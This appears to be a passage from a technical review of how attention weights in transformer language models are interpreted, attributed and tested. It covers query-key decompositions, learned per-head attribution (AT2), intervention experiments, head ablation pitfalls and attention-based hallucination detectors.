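Suppose the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary". The table uses invented numbers to show how the score for attending to "Sue" might split. Each cell is the product of the two features' strengths and the interaction between them.

| Query feature (strength) | Key: "token after Mary" (1.5) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
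|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

The four terms add up to 4.4. Kamath and colleagues also found two strong interactions and weak cross terms in the real model. The head was both continuing a repeated sequence and searching for a relative's name, and its attention weight combined the two.

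Researchers tested such explanations by intervening on the model. In the "Aunt Sally" text, they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally", but only in the score computations of a selected 3–10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Holding the attention of all other heads fixed let them get this effect with fewer than half as many heads, because it prevented later heads from partly compensating for the change.

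Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model confirms that a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. They found no clear evidence for the more obvious mechanism, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of the heads in these groups moved their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

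The method explains scores, not weights, and a score of 4.4 leads to a large weight only if the other tokens score lower. Some terms therefore have no effect on the weights. For example, a query feature's interaction with a constant that is part of every key raises every score in the row equally. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms for competing tokens, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

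The number of possible pairs is another difficulty. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, which allows about 600 million pairs. The paper narrows these pairs to 10,000 candidates for each behaviour it describes.

### Tracing what caused a head to attend

Other methods avoid the dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that might make a head attend. They pair each query $q$ with keys $k$ that match it in that property and with keys that don't, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and subtract the averages:

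$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[\,qk^\top\mid\text{match}\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,qk^\top\mid\text{no match}\,]$$

The remainder is the part of the query-key interaction that depends on the property. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the few directions in which the head represents the property.

Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up a single direction. Swapping the parts of two tokens' keys that lay in the space of those five directions moved attention from one category to another, though not all of it. In another test, the text listed the item in each of nine boxes, and the model had to find one item's box. Some heads used both the item's identity and its place in the order. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.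 In one example, the part based on order also favoured a wrong box, an error that could easily be missed in the final weights.

The weakness of this approach is that researchers must know what to look for. They could use it to confirm that a head compares countries, but they would not have got the idea from it. It does show how much of a score the known properties leave unexplained, which was a visible share in Lee and colleagues' example.

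Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take a single attention weight and work backwards to its causes, an approach they call attention-causal communication. They need neither a dictionary nor a guess about the property:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the two tokens into the outputs of all the earlier heads and feed-forward layers, plus the embedding.
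3. Split each output further along the directions to which the head's query-key matrix responds. Each combination of a source and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top down until the weight falls below a threshold.

Because the last step recomputes the softmax each time, it accounts for the competition between tokens. Repeating the procedure for every head that a signal came from traces a circuit back to the input. The earlier version of the method ignored the softmax, and its circuits for one well-known task in GPT-2 small averaged 639 connections, compared with 154 for the new version. A language model could describe 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small well enough to tell texts that activate them from random texts, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

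The task was to complete sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. One head in GPT-2 small attends from the final "to" to that name and copies it. When the right name came second, as Kelly does here, the head responded to a signal that the automatic description called the second item in a parallel pair, but when it came first, the head relied on more general signals about repeated structure. The heat maps would look equally sensible in both cases, with the weight on the right name, and would not show that the model had found it in different ways.

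### From a pattern to a tested claim

A head's attention pattern is a good source of hypotheses about what the head does. To test a hypothesis, researchers need inputs designed to break it, such as random tokens, lists that include a foreign city, or every year from 1000 to 1999. Examples chosen because the head attends strongly are a poor substitute, since they rarely include cases where the hypothesis fails.

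The head's attention weights alone don't show whether it matters to the output. The test on 185 sentences about cities measured only those weights, so it doesn't show that the model uses the mismatch for anything. Franco and colleagues' removal step likewise tests what would lower a weight, although they also found that removing the signals often affected the model's answers. Kamath and colleagues' changes to the banana features are stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour, because they changed the model's answer.

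Adding up contributions can't replace such a test. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces a prediction back through the queries, keys and values of every head in one run of the model. On the same task of completing a sentence with a name, the method recovered three connections that earlier researchers had established by intervening, each in at least 95% of cases. But it also gave a lot of credit to parts of the first layer. When Chen and colleagues removed the task from the text, those parts kept their credit, while the parts known to matter lost theirs. Comparing a text with a matched version that lacks the task is therefore a useful check on any account of a single prediction.

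It is also unclear whether a single head is the right thing to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues replaced an attention layer with a trained substitute whose features could each combine the patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and more of those features connected seemingly unrelated tokens. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts and found that the parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even attention to the previous token, perhaps the simplest pattern, was spread across heads.

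Luger and colleagues suspect that large models also spread behaviours over several heads, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example. If such behaviours are common, the heads that make sense on their own may be the easy cases. A head whose pattern looks like noise may then also contribute to a behaviour that is visible only when several heads are studied together.

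## Whether attention predicts what happens when the input or the attention is changed

The 2019 experiments tested the removal and reweighting claims on small recurrent classifiers. The results may not hold for language models, which have hundreds of heads with different patterns. Since 2025, several groups have tested language models. Some use attention weights to predict what happens when part of the text is removed, and others change the weights and measure whether the output changes.

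### Learning how far to trust each head

Ablation can show which sentences of a document an answer depended on, but it is slow because every removal needs another run of the model and every new answer needs new removals. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) try to predict the results of ablation from the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Averaging the weights over all heads had worked well for some models and badly for others, so their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns a coefficient for each head.

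AT2 gives a piece of text $s$ the score

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_h \theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of $s$, added up over those tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. Llama-3.1-8B therefore needs 1,024 coefficients. AT2 learns them as follows:

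1. Take 2,000 prompts with the model's own responses. For each one, remove every context token with a probability of one half and record how likely the original response still is. Repeat this 32 times with different random removals.
2. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
3. Start with equal coefficients, which amounts to plain averaging, and adjust them until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (converted to log-odds).

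Here, removing a token means masking it so that no head can attend to it, while the other tokens keep their positions. Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but AT2 can then score a new response without removing any tokens. The main alternative fits a separate linear model to each response and needs at least 32 runs each time to do as well, so AT2 takes less computation overall after roughly 2,000 responses.

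Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge the scores by two measures. One is the top-$k$ drop, which is how much the log-probability of the response falls when the $k$ highest-scoring pieces of text are removed. A drop of 1 in natural-log units means the response is about 2.7 times less likely.

The linear datamodeling score also tests the other pieces. It is Spearman's rho between the predicted and actual results of many random removals. Suppose three sentences have scores of 5, 2 and 1. Removing the first leaves a total of 3, removing only the second leaves 6, and removing the last two leaves 5. The response should be least likely when the first sentence is removed and most likely when only the second is. If the real probabilities fall in that order, the linear datamodeling score is 1.

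The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and questions about documents, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and did about as well as the separate linear models. Scoring a response with AT2 took less than half as long as running the model once. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the distances of the three field goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Average attention gave its highest score to an arbitrary-looking token.

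This is good evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removing parts of the input. It doesn't show that the heads with large coefficients cause those effects. A head that attends to the same words as the important heads would predict the effects equally well, even if the rest of the model didn't use its output. It also doesn't show that raw heat maps are reliable, because AT2 needs thousands of removals to learn how much weight to give each head.

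Another limit, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, is that attention helps to produce the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the token the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to words relevant to both, although it will write at most one of them next.

### Other cheap scores from attention

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason in text about an image. The researchers mask regions of the image, such as objects or blocks of text, and learn one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task. AttnLRP passes a prediction back through the layers by fixed rules, and TAM builds a map from the model's intermediate activations.

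| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.31, probably because removing more regions usually does more damage, and a sum of positive scores rises with the number of regions even if the individual scores mean nothing. Average attention, at 0.40, is therefore only a little better than random scores. The learned coefficients use the same attention weights but match the best slow methods.

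However, the coefficients depend on the training data. When Kang and colleagues trained on one kind of task and tested on another, the score fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65, which is mostly no better than the gradient. Training on a mixture of tasks restored the score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that coefficients from a general dataset transferred well, but that dataset also consisted of questions and instructions about a given text. Kang and colleagues also trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. When the model was heading for a wrong answer, which is when a user most needs the forecasts, they became less accurate about a fifth of the way through its reasoning.

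Another approach replaces the learned coefficients with a fixed rule. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS). For each input token, MACS takes the largest attention weight from any head in each layer, multiplies it by 0.8, adds 0.2, and multiplies the results across layers. Adding 0.2 prevents the score from falling to zero when a token gets no attention in one layer. In a two-layer model, a token with a maximum weight of 0.5 in both layers would score 0.36, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.26, so the rule favours tokens that some head attends to in every layer.

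Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions about short passages. They masked the highest-ranked tokens and then the lowest-ranked ones, and compared the damage to the answer. The difference was 0.315 for MACS, 0.323 for AttnLRP and 0.082 for attention rollout. MACS slowed the model by 23% and AttnLRP by 53%. Taking the mean over heads instead of the maximum made MACS worse at locating the answer in the passage (0.570 instead of 0.601). That comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, though, because a method can locate the right answer without showing what the model used.

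The same problem is more serious in *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which trains a small network to turn BERT's attention into importance scores. For each token, the network receives 24 numbers, the attention weights to and from BERT's special start token in each of the last layer's 12 heads. It learns from rationales, which are words marked as justifying the correct label. People marked them for one dataset, and a language model supplied most of the training rationales for the other two. After training on two tasks, the network matched human rationales on the third more closely than 13 other methods did. For hate speech, its F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the next-best method.

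This test measures plausibility. Mihaila chose it instead of removing words, because removal creates unnatural text and other parts of a model can compensate for what is missing. But a network trained on human rationales learns to highlight the words that people expect, whether or not the classifier relied on them. The test also has problems as a measure of plausibility, since marking words at random scored 0.387 on judgements of grammar, higher than every method except Mihaila's own (0.468).

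### Why adding up scores can't be exact

AT2 and many other attribution methods, including LIME, give each piece of text a separate score and predict the effect of removing several pieces by adding up their scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers cannot represent such additive models because of their structure.

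The mismatch can arise in a single attention head. Suppose a head attends equally to the three words in "dull dull film", and each "dull" has a value of 1 and "film" has a value of 0. The output is the weighted average of these values, 2/3. Removing one "dull" lowers it to 1/2, and removing both lowers it to 0. The first removal lowers the output by 0.17 and the second by 0.50, because the softmax gives the remaining "dull" a larger share of the attention. An additive model has to assign the same drop to each removal.

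AT2 computes its scores from the text in question, then adds them up as fixed numbers, like any other additive model, so it can't be exactly right for transformers in general. It may still be a useful approximation, and to do well on the linear datamodeling score it only has to put the results of removals in roughly the right order. The error should be largest when a text repeats itself. If two sentences both state the answer, removing either one may change little while removing both changes a lot, and adding two fixed scores can't reproduce that. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights miss such interactions.

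Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, which combines token contributions through a softmax instead of a plain sum. They report that it can be substantially more faithful than competing surrogates, or about as good with a fraction of the computation.

### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya tested the reweighting claim, which forecasting removals doesn't test. They increased attention to function words and punctuation (articles, prepositions, commas and so on), which they suspected act as relays that carry context across a clause. If so, giving these tokens more attention should help a model use words further back. Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds a constant to the attention score of every such token, in every head and layer. With the largest constant, 2.0, average attention to these tokens at a distance of five rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and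 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Model | Parameters | Repeats | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

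Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it. They argue that a function word helps through the information in its vector, which extra attention can't add to. To support this, they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this damaged a prediction 80 tokens later about a quarter as much as inserting random words did. But they put the random words in random places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the comma's effect.

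They list several limits. They confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, and the attention sink may have absorbed it at longer distances. Two repeats are too few for firm conclusions about the LLaMA models. All the models were small, had no instruction training, and were tested on English Wikipedia text of at most 512 tokens. The method also treated every head alike.

It's also unclear how strongly the method acted on most heads. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus, so a head that gave function words 10% of its weight would then give them 45%. The average rise of 16% to 24% looks small by comparison. The largest harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B also came from the smallest constant, 0.1, which suggests noise.

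The outcome measure is a bigger problem. The table reports effects in percentage points of "degradation", which the paper defines only as the fall in average attention with distance. If the table uses the same definition, the experiment provides little evidence about the models' predictions.

A separate experiment measured behaviour by giving the models four invented facts about people with rare names and testing whether they ranked the right name above the other three. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. This seems to be what attention would predict, because attention fell less with distance in OPT-1.3B (by 82%) than in LLaMA-3.2-1B (by 90%), although Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. The better evidence for their view is that both models retrieved better at longer distances, where average attention was lower.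 But the spacing between the facts also changed, which may explain the improvement.

### Moving a learned pattern into an earlier model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, report a case where changing attention had a large effect. They used Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. They chose single prompts, such as a string of digits followed by all but the last digit of the same string. In many training runs, the probability of the correct next token stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

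To test whether attention caused the jump, they took the checkpoints just before and just after it:

1. Run the later model on the prompt and record the attention pattern of one head.
2. Run the earlier model on the same prompt, forcing that head to use the recorded pattern. The head still reads its own value vectors, and the other parameters stay as they were.
3. Record the change in the probability of the correct token.
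4. Repeat this for every head, choose the 16 with the largest effect, and transplant all their patterns together.

The transplanted patterns recovered most of the difference between the two models, and transplanting more heads gave a larger gain. In the digit task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it needed to copy, the two steps of an induction circuit. In a sentence where the answer was "Mary", the earlier model's head put much of its weight on "John", while the later model's put most on "Mary".

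This strongly supports the reweighting claim in these cases, because changing the weights changed the answer while the text stayed the same. It also partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-made weights, since a trained model had produced every pattern. Combining a new pattern with older value vectors is still artificial, but the two models were at most 1,000 training steps apart.

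The experiment probably exaggerates the gain, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads and measured their effect on the same prompt. They also left out heads that were turning into attention sinks, although many of these were among the most influential. This makes the mechanism look simpler than it was, since part of the improvement may come from heads becoming inactive. In the copying task, the sets of 16 heads chosen for different prompts had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set), compared with 0.05 by chance. The tasks were simple, and nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models.

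A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern. On one version of the task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bonus to the scores of the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

### Average attention and the pattern of one head

The results for function words and for transplanted patterns are compatible because the two interventions were very different. Dangal and Shakya pushed every head's attention towards a whole class of words, whether or not those words were relevant to what the head does. Extra attention to commas doesn't help a head that copies names, and it has to be taken from other words, possibly including the name. Baherwani and colleagues instead gave particular heads the exact pattern that those heads later learned for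 that prompt.

Averaging attention across heads can also hide the changes that affect the answer. If 16 of the 672 heads in LLaMA-3.2-3B moved all their weight from the wrong word to the right one, the average would shift by only 2.4% of the weight, which would be almost invisible on a heat map. Heads with little effect on the answer could change the average much more. This fits AT2's advantage over plain averaging, since its learned coefficients let a few informative heads count for more than the rest.

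The null results are therefore evidence against using average attention to measure what drives behaviour, but they don't show that attention patterns in general have no effect. Dangal and Shakya recommend studying individual heads instead.

### What a sound head ablation needs

Researchers who study individual heads often start by ablating them, but the results can mislead even on a simple task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested the method on GPT-2 small. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth.

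Ablation can remove the wrong thing. GPT-2 places the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer side by side and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. To ablate a head, its part must be set to zero before this multiplication. A program that Huang audited set values to zero after it, which deletes an arbitrary piece of the combined output. The measured effects of ablating each of the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 between the two versions, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

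The measure of performance must also be able to show a change. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying examples correctly and 0% of a set of addition problems. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and at 99.5%, the probability a model gives to the correct answer can fall a lot without changing its answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can rise or fall in both cases.

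Any ranking of 144 heads will have a top five, so the choice of heads needs to be checked on new data. Huang chose the heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had an effect as large as the chosen five.

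These checks show that the five heads matter for copying, but not that they are specific to it. To test this, Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on addition. The difference was larger than for random heads, but not significantly so ($p=0.078$), and a planned repeat with 500 examples per task gave weaker evidence ($p=0.274$). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the chosen heads did affect copying more than addition ($p=0.001$).

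Another reason for doubt is that three of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on an earlier layer. They may well do general processing that many tasks need. Huang also used only zero ablation, so part of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Mean ablation would be a useful check.

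## Attention statistics as predictors of wrong answers

Attention weights might help tell right answers from wrong ones even where they don't explain the model's behaviour. Language models often produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The usual ways to catch them, such as sampling several answers to see if they agree, take extra computation. A model computes its attention weights anyway, so if their general shape differs between right and wrong answers, they could be used to flag likely errors with almost no added computation. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for judging how far to trust an answer, lists 20 that use attention heads.

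Researchers usually evaluate such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Distance from uniform attention

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Gijs van Dijk measures how concentrated each head's attention is by computing, for every token of an answer, the KL divergence of the head's attention row from a uniform row. He averages these values over the answer to get one number per head. He then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internals as input, to predict from these numbers the probability that the answer is right. The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero. Answers counted as right if they matched the reference.

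| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice, common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These AUROCs are well above chance, but the TruthfulQA and TriviaQA rows should be read with caution. Each TruthfulQA run used only 272 questions, fewer than the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical, including accuracy, calibration error and error bars, which suggests a copying mistake.

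On HotpotQA with Mistral, Van Dijk's probe scored 0.78, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the topology of attention graphs, 0.70 for semantic entropy (which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ) and 0.55 for perplexity. He took the comparison figures from an earlier paper, and his probe had an advantage over semantic entropy and perplexity because it learned from labelled answers and they don't. Other trained probes make a fairer comparison. On TriviaQA with Llama, a probe on the residual stream scored 0.850 and a probe on a different summary of attention scored 0.836, both slightly above his 0.835. On TruthfulQA, his probe led by about 0.08.

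### How readily the weights would move

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, score a head by how easily its weights would shift if its attention scores changed. The derivative of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is $w_i(1-w_i)$. Adding these up over a row gives the trace of the softmax's matrix of derivatives, $J$:

$$\mathrm{tr}(J)=\sum_i w_i(1-w_i)=1-\sum_i w_i^2$$

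The second step uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. Over $n$ tokens, the trace ranges from 0, when one token has all the weight, to $1-1/n$, when all the weights are equal.

| Row of weights | Sum of squares | Trace | First weight after its score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.269 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.973 |

The same nudge moves the first weight by 0.019 in the spread-out row and by 0.003 in the peaked one.

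They hypothesise that training stabilises the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so that further training would hardly change them. If so, an answer that relies on easily changed patterns is less likely to have support in the training data. To test this, they ran five checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the correct answers supplied. Between checkpoints, the trace fell further on the questions the model had learned most about than on a control group. The effect was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the questions where the correct answer had lost the most probability, the trace changed about as much as in the control group.

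A head can also have a low trace because it is confidently attending to the wrong word, or because it is idle and puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink. The average trace over all heads must therefore partly reflect how many heads are idle. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a real training update depends on the gradient that reaches a head, which they didn't measure.

Using the trace to detect wrong answers requires no training. The method averages the trace over the tokens and heads and treats a higher value as a sign of a wrong answer. The researchers tested it on TriviaQA, HotpotQA, medical exam questions (MedMCQA), claim verification (FEVER) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows averages over the datasets, and its Qwen3 column also averages over models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

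| Untrained score | Qwen3 | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trace | 0.812 | 0.733 | 0.536 | 0.741 |
| Weight each token gives itself | 0.734 | 0.740 | 0.501 | 0.688 |
| Certainty the model states in words | 0.694 | 0.645 | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| Entropy of next-token probabilities | 0.595 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.642 |

The trace has the best average, but three of the five models are from the Qwen3 family, where it does best. If each family had equal weight, the trace would score 0.69 and next-token entropy 0.67. On Llama, the trace is barely better than guessing. Results also vary by dataset, from 0.632 on FEVER to 0.879 on MATH.

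A probe trained on the traces of individual heads scored 0.867 on the dataset its training examples came from, about the same as a probe on the residual stream (0.868). On other datasets, the head-trace probe dropped to about 0.74, no better than the untrained average. The paper reports both 0.739 and 0.62 for the residual-stream probe on other datasets, so it is unclear whether the trace transfers better.

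### Whether the informative heads are shared

Van Dijk found no head that his probes selected in all three models. This is weak evidence that the models share no type of head, because he matched heads by layer and by their arbitrary numbers, which can differ between models for heads of the same type.

Depth is a more sensible basis for comparison. The middle third of the layers held 54% of the selected heads in Llama, 46% in Mistral and 36% in Qwen, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Ostmeier and colleagues also point to the middle layers. In their models, the layers that contributed most were on average 33% to 57% of the way through the network. This is weak evidence, because layers picked at random would average about 50%.

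Within one model, heads can be matched properly. None of them appeared on all four of van Dijk's datasets, although one in Mistral's last layer appeared on three. Part of the variation may be arbitrary, because many heads carry much the same information. When he dropped the 50 most influential heads from the probe on TriviaQA, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. (This isn't an ablation of the model. The heads kept working, and only the probe lost access to them.)

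The two studies also disagree about the direction of the signal. Ostmeier and colleagues associate wrong answers with spread-out attention, whereas van Dijk found more cases of extremely concentrated attention in wrong answers. Both could be right about different errors, since attention may spread out when a model lacks the relevant knowledge and concentrate when a word misleads it. A trained probe can handle this by giving some heads positive coefficients and others negative ones, but an untrained average has to assume one direction.

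### Why a predictor need not be an explanation

Neither statistic depends on which token gets the weight. A head that puts 0.97 of its attention on "Paris" and one that puts 0.97 on a comma have the same trace and the same divergence from uniform. Even a good detector built on these numbers therefore can't identify which words led to the wrong answer.

It also doesn't show that the shape of the attention caused the error. Suppose someone asks a model where an obscure painter was born, and the model never learned the birthplace. Its answer will probably be wrong. Heads that normally retrieve facts about a familiar name may also find no good match and spread their weight. The spread would then predict the error, but sharpening the weights wouldn't supply the missing fact. To support a causal claim, researchers would have to change the spread of attention and check whether the answers got better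 or worse. Neither study did this, and van Dijk says plainly that his signal is predictive and that the probe is not an explanation.

When a model hallucinates in answering a question about an image, too little attention to the image may not be the cause. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a case in which attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the false answer. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard attention weights as too indirect, so they measure the effect of heads by replacing their outputs with noise.

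Deciding which answers a person should check doesn't require an explanation. But the detector has to keep working on new questions, and whether it does depends on what it actually detects.

### Length, names, difficulty and domain

Answer length could be a confounder. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 on three question-answering datasets. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which analyses questions about financial filings, hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Van Dijk tested length alone on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.36, which he counts as a weak reverse correlation. Reversing the prediction gives 0.64, the low end of the range in *The Illusion of Progress*. Attention can also diverge further from uniform in longer texts, which might account for some of the concentrated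 attention he saw in wrong answers. Testing the probe on answers of equal length would be a better check.

The labels can make this worse. Exact matching, which Ostmeier and colleagues used for several datasets, marks a correct but wordy answer as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when a language model, rather than a measure of word overlap, judged the answers.

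Unfinished answers are a related risk. Ostmeier and colleagues stopped generation at 768 tokens and excluded truncated answers from the training data but not from the tests. On the medical questions, the two smaller Qwen3 models wrote over 500 tokens of reasoning on average and got only 29% and 39% right, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been cut off. If so, the trace may partly detect unfinished text. That would help explain why it did so well on Qwen3 and so badly on Llama, which answers without a reasoning stage.

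A surface difference may also explain a result in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan gave three models ready-made right and wrong answers and tested how well the entropy of attention from the last token separated them. AUROC was 0.866 to 0.941 on a dataset that supplies a passage of evidence with each question, and 0.489 to 0.774 on three datasets that don't. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant evidence when the passage supports the answer. But the signal was strongest in the first layer, where the last token's query can't yet contain anything from the passage or the rest of the answer. The length of the answer or its final token seems a more likely cause, especially as *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in the same collection were longer.

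Named entities (people, places and organisations) could confound the signal in a similar way, if wrong answers contain more of them. Van Dijk reports that they make up about 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence, and concludes that the signal is concentrated in factual words. However, named entities seem to have made up 961 of the 1,445 words he analysed, or 67%, so they were only slightly over-represented. The most extreme 1% of those words would also number only about 15.

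Question difficulty probably matters more. Van Dijk's probe reached 0.767 on TriviaQA from the prompt alone, compared with 0.871 from the answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) also predicts errors from the prompt, most reliably when the possible answers are short and constrained. A detector of hard questions is useful, but it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

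Differences between subjects can hide a link between attention and wrong answers. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, gave Llama 3.1-8B right and wrong numerical answers and measured each token's attention weight on itself. For the largest errors, this statistic scored 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on historical dates and 0.65 on counting words, but only 0.60 when they pooled the three. Its typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold worked for all three.

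The remedy was to compare each answer with copies in which the number was 1, 2 or 5 higher or lower. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.55 to 0.89. The comparison also controls for difficulty, because the question stays the same, and largely for length. But someone must locate the answer in the text and invent plausible alternatives, which is easy for numbers and harder for an open-ended reply. Without the comparison, the statistic also flagged irrelevant answers (0.96) and incomplete ones (0.83), so a high value doesn't show what is wrong with an answer.

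It is also unclear how much attention adds to other signals. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* trained probes on progressively larger sets of features. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe using the meanings of 20 sampled answers scored 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised the score to 0.884, and adding the residual stream raised it to 0.908. Adding the outputs of individual heads and feed-forward layers raised it only to 0.910. All the probes did worse on answers the model was confident about, where users are least likely to catch errors unaided.

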